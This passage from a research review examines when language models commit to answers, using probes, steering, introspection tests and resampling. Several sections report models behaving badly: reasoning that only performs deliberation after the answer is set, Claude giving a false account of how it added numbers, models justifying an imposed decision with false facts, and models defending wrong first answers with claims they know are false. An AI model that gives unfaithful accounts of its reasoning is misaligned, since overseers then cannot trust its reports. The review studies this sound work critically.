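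Maar and colleagues found almost the same pattern by adding average differences between the hidden states for different rhymes to the models' hidden states. Changes at the first line's last word worked in all 23 models, though less well in the models that rhymed worst. Changes at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They also examined the words before the rhyme, which Ma and Rui didn't. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

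To test whether such lines lead up to their endings, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, only the rest of the second line could indicate the original rhyme sound. All the models produced a word with that sound more often than chance. Lines written under the altered rhyme led to the new sound about as reliably as normal lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan backward to some extent.

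### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which may have hidden any help from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, so their test could detect weaker clues. But a model can pass their test by preparing only the last few words. "In a golden" suggests "light", even if the model had not planned an ending when it wrote "Soaring above". Both results would make sense if these models improvise most of a line and plan the last phrase.

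Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry information about the rhyme into the second line. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the choice of words only at certain points, usually late in the second line. This also suggests planning over a short distance, although the evidence comes from only one model.

An intervention at one position can miss a plan. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the last word of the first line or only the line break, Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme. It did badly only when they blocked both. Lindsey and colleagues didn't analyse the last word of the first line, so they couldn't tell how much Claude still relied on it. The substitute networks that Lindsey, Hanna, Nainani and their colleagues used can also miss features.

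Larger models generally plan more, at least within a family, but size can't be the only factor, because Gemma 2 9B used the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't. Ma and Rui leave open whether the design or training of Gemma-3-27B accounts for its behaviour. Instruction tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues found that versions of the Gemma models without it use the line break in the same way.

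Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to predict text. Ordinary training also does little to encourage planning, for the reason Bachmann and Nagarajan identified in their path-finding task. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model that writes "a" has to continue from "a", so planning may help it more.

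The evidence on how further training affects planning is mixed. Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on Maar and colleagues' rhyme tests. Among the Qwen-3 models, though, the untuned versions were slightly better at choosing "an" and worse at choosing "is". Nainani and colleagues found that the untuned Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. Sometimes the untuned model planned badly. In the tetrahedral task, it prepared for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the features for that sign produced the right formula. Tuning may therefore do more to improve a model's plans than to create the ability to plan.

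Whether a model chooses a word in advance probably depends as much on the task as on the model. Writing the wrong article is an immediate mistake, whereas a model writing verse can usually find some rhyme however the line began. The carrot couplet may have favoured planning because few words both rhyme with "grab it" and relate to carrots.

The subway question requires little planning at the start of the reply. "You can take the" works before the name of any train, so a model can leave the route undecided until it has to name one without making its answer worse. "F" is the first word that depends on the destination.

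## Whether written reasoning and self-reports show when the answer was settled

A model that writes a chain of thought may choose the F train long before it names the F in its reply. Suppose it writes, "The F and the E both go to West 4th Street. The R stops at 8th Street but takes longer. The F seems easiest." This text doesn't show whether the model settled on the F by writing the comparison, or whether its hidden states at the end of the question had already made the F so likely that the comparison could hardly have ended differently.

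Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, use "think-to-talk" for a model that has its answer before explaining it, and "talk-to-think" for one that works out the answer by writing. A model can do both in one reply. For example, it may have the station from the start but work out the train in writing.

### Finding the point where the answer appears

Researchers stop the chain of thought at many points and try to predict the final answer from each. They can train a probe on the hidden states up to that point, or use forced answering, which means cutting the text there, adding a request for an immediate answer and checking which option the model favours. If both methods give the F after one sentence of reasoning, and the model still recommends the F three paragraphs later, those paragraphs probably didn't determine the answer.

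Forced answering can create the answer it is meant to detect, because the added request makes the model run several more forward passes, and it may settle on an answer only then. A probe avoids this problem because it adds no computation to the model's run, but late in the reasoning it may only detect an answer that the model has already written down. Probes are therefore most informative before the first word of reasoning, as long as they beat a predictor that sees only the question.

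Neither method shows that the model uses an early answer. Showing this requires intervening on the hidden states or changing the written reasoning.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Kudo and colleagues had models solve problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?" by writing out the steps. Finding B takes one addition and finding A takes two. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the best probe could read the value of B from its hidden states 99.7% of the time, but the value of A only 54.7% of the time. Both figures reached 100% once the model was writing. The model had therefore solved the one-step part before it started writing and solved the rest as it wrote. Reversing the order of the equations made little difference.

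The 54.7% is still far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing a digit. The states may have held partial information about A, or the equations themselves may have narrowed it down. In another version, the problem included a third variable that the model didn't need. A probe could also read that variable's value 99.1% of the time, so the model seems to have computed every easy value, whether or not it was needed. A value can therefore be decodable without being part of an answer the model is preparing.

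Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions. They probed the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning, in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random one it will answer "no". It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

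| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the written reasoning helped, the less well the probe could predict the answer beforehand. One would expect this if the model settles easy questions immediately and needs to write to settle hard ones.

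A probe can score almost perfectly even if the model's state contains nothing like "my answer is yes". In one of the anachronism questions, a soldier speaks into his iPhone at Iwo Jima. A model could represent that something is impossible without yet connecting this to the answer it has to give. Cox and colleagues accept this, and think their probes find general concepts such as "implausible", which are enough to determine the answer.

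Much larger models also behave differently on easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, both trained to reason at length before answering. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall of facts, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared a probe and forced answering with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and identified which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

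On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later in the text. R1's writing still sounded undecided after its answer had become predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose at each stage of the reasoning. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. These are differences between slopes, not the share of answers R1 had settled early. GPT-OSS's difference was similar to R1's on MMLU, at 0.435, but much larger on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.227, so a model's text can lag behind its hidden states even on hard questions.

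The gap between probe and monitor probably overstates how much the model concealed. The monitor was allowed to decline to answer so that it wouldn't solve the questions itself. It therefore measures what the model had written so far, not what a well-informed reader could have guessed from the question. The early-stopping test is more convincing. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, the models wrote up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so most of the reasoning on MMLU wasn't needed to get the answer.

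Visible hesitation was usually genuine. The model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. It was less clear whether the prediction shifted at the same moment as the written reasoning.

For some tasks, a probe can predict a model's answer only at the very end of its reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict models' answers on 12 tasks. One task was to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models went through the list one digit at a time. In a model trained for these tasks, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51 when only one digit remained, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97.

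A probe can fail even when the information is present in the model's states. Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading one token at a time did no better than chance on long chains of thought, and they had to combine the states from many tokens. Xu and colleagues read one state at a time, so their negative results could partly reflect the method. That seems unlikely for the counting task, because the models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without writing any reasoning.

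On questions about common sense and general knowledge, Xu and colleagues' probes found signs of the answer within the first few tokens. These early predictions were correct less often than the same model's direct answers without reasoning. They conclude that the early states hold a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan, though the probes may also have recovered only part of the information in those states. The signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the counting problems, with almost no loss of accuracy.

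The subway question is more like an MMLU question than a digit-counting task. If a model's training data described this trip many times, the model could represent the F train as its answer before it starts to reason. For a trip between obscure stations with two changes of train, it might work out the route only while writing its reasoning.

### Decisions about what to do

Models also decide whether to act, for example whether to look up a route with a tool or answer from memory. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests that came with descriptions of the available tools. A linear probe predicted whether the model would call a tool before it wrote the first reasoning token. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 for three.

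The probe's accuracy then fell early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 100% by the end. Its first prediction matched its last more than 80% of the time, so the decision may have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

Some of these decisions were probably obvious from the prompt. If a user asks for a song and the list contains no tool that plays music, a predictor given only the text could also do well. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) compared a probe with a text-only predictor on a different decision. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and chose whether to speak up, for example to correct a wrong date, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe reached an AUC of 0.664 and the text-only predictor reached 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

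The model therefore seems to have made this decision while reasoning. But Mendi and Bent warn that the last figure may show only that the probe picked up the decision from the finished reasoning, where it is often clear.

In a version of the same model trained to give its decision immediately, the decision was decodable at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The task and the type of network were the same, so training can shift when a decision forms, from the end of the reasoning to before the model writes its first token.

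### Changing the early answer

Kudo and colleagues tested whether the early value of B affected the final answer by patching in states from a problem in which B had a different value. The answer changed to match the new value in all 2,000 test problems. When they repeated the patch but forced the model to keep the steps it had originally written, the answer never changed. The early value affected the answer only because the model wrote it down and then used what it had written.

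Cox and colleagues found that written reasoning can also overrule an early answer. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the reasoning. But when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where the early answer had been easiest to decode.

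Mendi and Bent found that deleting reasoning can change a model's decisions by disturbing the usual format. Cutting the reasoning short changed many of their model's decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Disturbing the format was enough to push the model towards speaking up almost every time, as it does without reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content had a modest influence. The format effect makes reasoning look more important than it is, so it doesn't undermine Cox and colleagues' finding that most answers stayed the same without any reasoning.

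In other experiments, researchers change the hidden states to try to reverse the model's decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the states from before the reasoning, separately for cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the hidden states or subtracting it reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions. At the strongest setting, the rate ranged from 11%, when they discouraged GLM-Z1-9B from using tools on one set of requests, to 79%, when they encouraged it on the other. Using a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task instead reversed no decisions, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

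The models often justified the imposed decision. In one example, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play songs, but after the change it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, a model pushed towards "yes" on a sports question supported its answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

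These experiments show that the direction found before the reasoning can control the decision, but not that the early state normally does so, because both teams kept adding the direction while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B changed its decision much more often when it reasoned first than when it answered directly (62% against 29% in one comparison), perhaps because a longer text gave the added direction more tokens to act on. A stricter test would change only the state before the first reasoning token.

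Cox and colleagues argue that the model can also reach its answer independently of the reasoning it writes. Sometimes it stated correct facts and then drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, it wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is therefore implausible. If the push had worked only by changing the reasoning, the reasoning should have supported the new answer. But they acknowledge that they also applied the push at the tokens of the final answer, so it may have directly made "No" more likely there.

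General damage to the model could also explain the changed answers. In 108 of 200 sampled responses with changed answers, the language model that classified them found both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow. Pushing in a random direction also changed many answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%, as expected if the model were guessing. But the probe's direction always changed more answers than a random one, most clearly in the two largest models, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

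When Cox and colleagues repeated the work on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the push had hardly more effect than a random one. The early answer was also harder to decode on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9 but pushing didn't change the answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded with reasoning models, but they tested decisions about tools, so the task, the model or the method could explain the difference.

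### Claude's explanation of its addition

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced the path from Dallas to Austin. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its features estimated the size of the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these led to the model's answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

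This is the method taught in schools, and the model will have been trained on many explanations of it. The model gave a plausible description of how someone might add the numbers, much as people give reasons for choices they didn't make. It gave this false explanation after it had written "95", so the explanation isn't evidence against an answer held in advance. But because a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, its statement that it considered three trains and then chose the F is poor evidence that it did so.

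A self-report is better evidence if it changes when researchers change the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes this one of his requirements for introspection. He also requires that the model could not have inferred the state from its own earlier text.

### A word put in the model's mouth

In one experiment, Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it had been an accident.

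Claude Opus 4.1 could have worked out from the text alone that the filled-in word was an accident, because "bread" is a strange response to a sentence about something else. So Lindsey repeated the test with the same text, but added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the filled-in word. The model then called the word an accident significantly less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

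Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he compared the effect with that of adding a vector for some other word. He also tried adding the "bread" vector after the filled-in word, which had no similar effect, and checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to confirm that the vector hadn't overwritten it. The effect appeared only in layers slightly past the middle of the network. It was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many other Claude models showed it more weakly.

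The model's verdict therefore depended on hidden states computed before the word, which the KV cache keeps available. This is evidence against the idea that a model can judge its earlier words only by rereading them, but it doesn't establish that the model had stored an intention. The added vector may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, and the model may have worked out only afterwards that it would have been likely to say "bread". Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from recomputing the choice from the text to looking up an earlier prediction, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

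The experiment made the model treat "bread" as its own choice when it wasn't. This shows what the model's report depends on, but not that such reports are usually right.

G. and Lindsey (2026) followed this up with open models in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They found that models trained as assistants have largely settled the topic of a reply to an open-ended prompt before writing its first token, whereas models trained only to predict text have not. When they started the reply on a different topic, the assistant models became less certain of what to write next. This is consistent with the models having chosen a topic in advance, although an unusual opening might make any text harder to continue.

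The same study found that models can detect whether someone else wrote the start of their reply, but they do so through a separate mechanism that operates only just before they give their answer. The models apparently assess whether a word was intended when someone asks, rather than labelling it when it appears.

### Reports of injected thoughts

Lindsey's best-known experiment tests whether a model can notice a concept that someone has added to its hidden states. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He injected vectors for 50 words, making each vector with the "Tell me about" prompt that the Jacobian lens study later adopted. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before the word appeared in its reply and identified the thought correctly.

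With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models on general release reported an injected thought. Adding the same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the injection wasn't simply making it more likely to agree.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the model's wording even though the model denied detecting it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

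In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens to look for the source of such reports. The researchers injected nothing but started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown at a comma in the user's question. The report of an injection was false, but the word the model was about to name seems to have been present before the reply began.

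To test this, they injected the lens vector for another word into the states at the question. The model named that word in most trials. When they injected "lightning", for example, the model reported lightning at the right point in its reply, and the word didn't become likely earlier. The part of a concept's vector that lay in the J-space worked almost as well as the lens vector. The rest of the concept's vector produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

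This is the closest these self-reports come to showing an answer held before it is written. A state at the question determined which word the model would name later, without making the model write the word early. But the researchers had chosen the word, and the question asked the model to report whatever it found. When a model recommends the F train, it makes the choice itself, and the experiment doesn't show that a model could report when it had made such a choice.

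Other researchers doubt that injected-thought reports involve much introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. These models could often detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying what it was, and they tended to guess common words for concrete things. In Lindsey's study, a version of Opus 4 sometimes reported thoughts when none had been injected, most often "apple" and "elephant". Noticing a disturbance is weak evidence that a model can read an answer from its own states. Correctly identifying the injected thought is more relevant, but models do this less reliably.

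Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

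But a prompt about an obsession with bread presumably also puts bread into the hidden states. A model that reports a thought about bread would be right about what the thought contained but wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues agree that confusing the two sources doesn't rule out monitoring, but they argue that the original test can't show that it happens. They couldn't run their version on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so his results may or may not have the same explanation.

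In small models, a "yes" to the question about injected thoughts can simply reflect a general bias towards "yes" caused by the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared this question with factual questions whose answer is "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection pushed the models towards "yes" almost equally on both. Lindsey had ruled out this explanation for Opus 4.1, so results from small models don't necessarily apply to large ones, or vice versa.

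Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and the effect was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant. They conclude that later training largely brings out the ability. The same training may also suppress it in some cases, because it teaches a model what to say about itself.

A model's denial can also be wrong. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied in its replies that anyone had injected a concept, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its middle layers. These signs faded towards the output. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So if a model says it hadn't thought of a train before it wrote "F", its hidden states may still have favoured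 one.

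## Repeated questions and secret-keeping games

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, restart its reply from the middle, or play a game in which it has to keep a secret. These tests don't require access to the model's hidden states or trust in what it reports about itself. They can show how much an answer varies and at which token it stops varying. Because of the chain rule, outputs alone can't show whether the model represented a route before it wrote "You".

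### Ten answers to one question

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about path-dependence raises the question of how often a model contradicts itself. Counting different replies would exaggerate this, since "You can take the F" and "Take the F train" are different texts with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the variation in meaning instead. The method has three steps:

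1. Have the model answer the question several times, drawing tokens at random.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ_k p_k · ln p_k.

In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, p_k is the share of answers in group k. The entropy is 0 if all answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups.

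Suppose a model answers the subway question ten times and never uses the same words twice (the answers are invented):

| Number of answers | Train | Station | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | F | West 4th Street | Yes |
| 3 | E | West 4th Street | Yes |
| 2 | R | 8th Street | Yes |
| 1 | R | West 4th Street | No |

If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Grouping the answers by route gives 1.28. Grouping them only by where to get off gives two groups, of eight and two answers, and an entropy of 0.50. Most of the variation is therefore in the wording and the choice of train. The grouping rule can also be too strict. An answer that adds the travel time implies the shorter answer, but the shorter one doesn't imply it, so the rule would put the two in different groups although they agree.

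Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than measures based on single-token probabilities, both in question answering and in longer texts.

High entropy doesn't always indicate an error, though. Nine of the ten answers above are correct, and the entropy would still be 1.06 without the wrong one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. That is reasonable for a question with one right answer, but the subway question has several.

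Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. A model that wrongly sent every traveller to West 4th Street on the R would have an entropy of 0. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes like this. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a consistent mistake by an open model that had to decide how to get to a car wash. The model settled on the wrong answer in 85 to 100% of runs, depending on the condition. In one run, it reasoned carefully and recommended walking, without working out how the car would get there.

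Semantic entropy can separate reliable answers from unreliable ones because a model's answers agree in meaning on some questions and scatter on others. Random draws therefore don't make the content of every answer arbitrary, and path-dependence is a serious problem mainly where the model's knowledge doesn't settle the answer. But agreement doesn't show that the model had the route in advance, since it could work out the station after writing "F".

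Researchers have also tried to predict this variation from hidden states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict the measured entropy. *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains that such a probe needs only one forward pass and no sampled answers, so researchers could apply it at the end of the question, before the model writes a reply. Success at that point would show that the hidden state carries information about how much the answers will vary, but not that it carries the answers themselves, since the probe might succeed by detecting only that the question is obscure.

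### Where an answer forks

Asking a question repeatedly compares whole answers. To find the token that decides an answer, researchers restart the same reply from many different points. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5:

1. The model wrote one answer, always taking the most likely token.
2. At each position, the researchers listed every token with a probability of at least 5%.
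3. They had the model continue 30 times from each of these tokens and recorded the final answers.
4. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities, which gave the probability of each final answer at that point in the text.

Analysing a single reply took about a million tokens, so they limited themselves to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model sampled "Mia", and almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. That one token settled the answer, and the rest of the text followed from it, including a false claim that Sara was in a particular film.

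Some forks occurred in less obvious places. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote a different token.

A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of the replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 27 to 43% of the replies to mathematics and knowledge questions, in 7% of stories, and in none of the coin-flip problems. In most replies without a sudden change, the model favoured the same final answer throughout.

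Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have an intention before they speak, whereas language models may decide what to say as they go. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but accidentally says "hole", is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. They didn't test people, and their results support this description of the model only for some replies. In six of the seven tasks, most replies had no detectable fork. In a reply without a fork, the model may have represented the answer from the start, or it may have worked the answer out step by step with a calculation it almost never gets wrong.

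Thirty continuations also give a noisy estimate. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 continuations. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore used 200 per token, or 200 per sentence for a reasoning model, on 100 multiple-choice questions. The probabilities then changed smoothly, apart from sharp jumps at a few points, and the remaining noise shrank almost exactly as expected for independent draws. Most tokens therefore hardly change the answer probabilities, and much of the instability seen in smaller samples is sampling noise. The study covered two models with 8 billion parameters, so sharp jumps may be more or less common in larger models.

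In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied choices such as whether to refuse a request or take the side of a user who was in the wrong. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models. Depending on the model and the test, 23 to 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome. The researchers say that on the other prompts, where all ten responses had the same outcome, the model had effectively decided before it began to reason. But ten matching responses don't establish this, because a model that refuses 90% of the time has a 35% chance of refusing ten times in a row.

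In one of their examples, the model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each opening had only ten continuations, so the difference could easily be due to chance rather than the choice of word.

### Hidden states along the way

Researchers can restart a reply from a given token to see which answers are still possible, then check whether the hidden state there carries the same information. Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at the ends of sentences. The probes predicted whether a behaviour was more likely than not with 64 to 91% accuracy.

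The reasoning written so far may also reveal which answer the model is heading toward. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two probes to predict the probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B's possible final answers. One probe used the hidden states of Llama, which had written the text, and the other used those of Gemma 2 2B, which had only read it. The error was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

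Most of the information was available to any capable reader, but Llama's states contained somewhat more. The extra information could be about Llama's coming choice and not apparent from the words, or the difference may arise because Gemma is smaller and worse at processing arithmetic. The experiment used only ten questions.

Zur and colleagues also tried to change Llama's answer partway through a response. One question asked for the profit or loss on a book, and the correct answer was a 3% profit. Llama wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. Adding a vector for the correct answer to the hidden states often led Llama to give that answer if the researchers did it before the word "loss", but almost never from that word on. The intervention tended to succeed at tokens where Llama was still fairly likely to reach the correct answer without it (a correlation of 0.57).

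In this example, the model committed when it wrote a word. That doesn't rule out earlier commitment in other replies. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that reasoning models often settle on their answer in a single sentence, well before they stop reasoning.

### Defending an early mistake

A model that answers before giving its reasons may go on to justify a wrong answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. On average, ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly.

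When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 isn't prime, it explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that staying consistent with their first word led the models to make claims they could identify as false.

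These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the models rejected each false claim by answering "no", and a model inclined to say "no" would reject many of them without knowing much. The questions were also unusually hard to answer immediately. Testing whether a large number is prime takes more successive steps than a transformer is thought to be able to do in one forward pass, so the models had to choose "Yes" or "No" before they could work out the answer. When Zhang and colleagues told them to think step by step, the models made no mistakes on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights.

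In these cases, the first word came from something less than a worked-out answer, and the explanation came from the first word.

More recent models still show signs of this in long replies. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined successive factual claims by Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be false if the previous one was false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model made far fewer errors after a true claim (29%, against 74% for the smallest), so its ratio had more room to grow, but its absolute increase was also larger, at about 21 percentage points against 6.

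Some false claims may follow others only because the model has little information about the subject. It may get both someone's college and the year wrong, for example, without either mistake causing the other. Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a series. Once an error is in the text, the model tends to continue from it in the same way each time, so a measure of disagreement is less likely to flag the claims that follow.

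### Thinking of a number

So far, the choice that fixes an answer has been in the text, but guessing games require a player to make a choice without writing it down. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds use the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. An honest human player has one object in mind throughout, whereas the chatbot's answers have only narrowed down the possibilities.

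Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a fixed acknowledgement that the model had done so, they asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, each time in a new conversation.

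If a player always has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1, even if some numbers are more popular than others. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered "no" to nearly every guess, perhaps because most guesses in such games are wrong. Only three models had a sum within 0.2 of 1.

An honest player with a fixed number must have a sum of 1, but a sum of 1 doesn't prove that the player has a fixed number. A version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09 for ten numbers, but 2.18 for three and 0.08 for twenty. At a low temperature, though, it answered almost like a player whose number is always 7. It said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, and to the other numbers almost never.

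In another of Huang and colleagues' games, models answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, on average after about 75 questions. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stored object. In their control experiment, however, they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct order of all the objects, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. This suggests that the lack of a stored object is only part of the explanation and that most of the contradictions had another cause.

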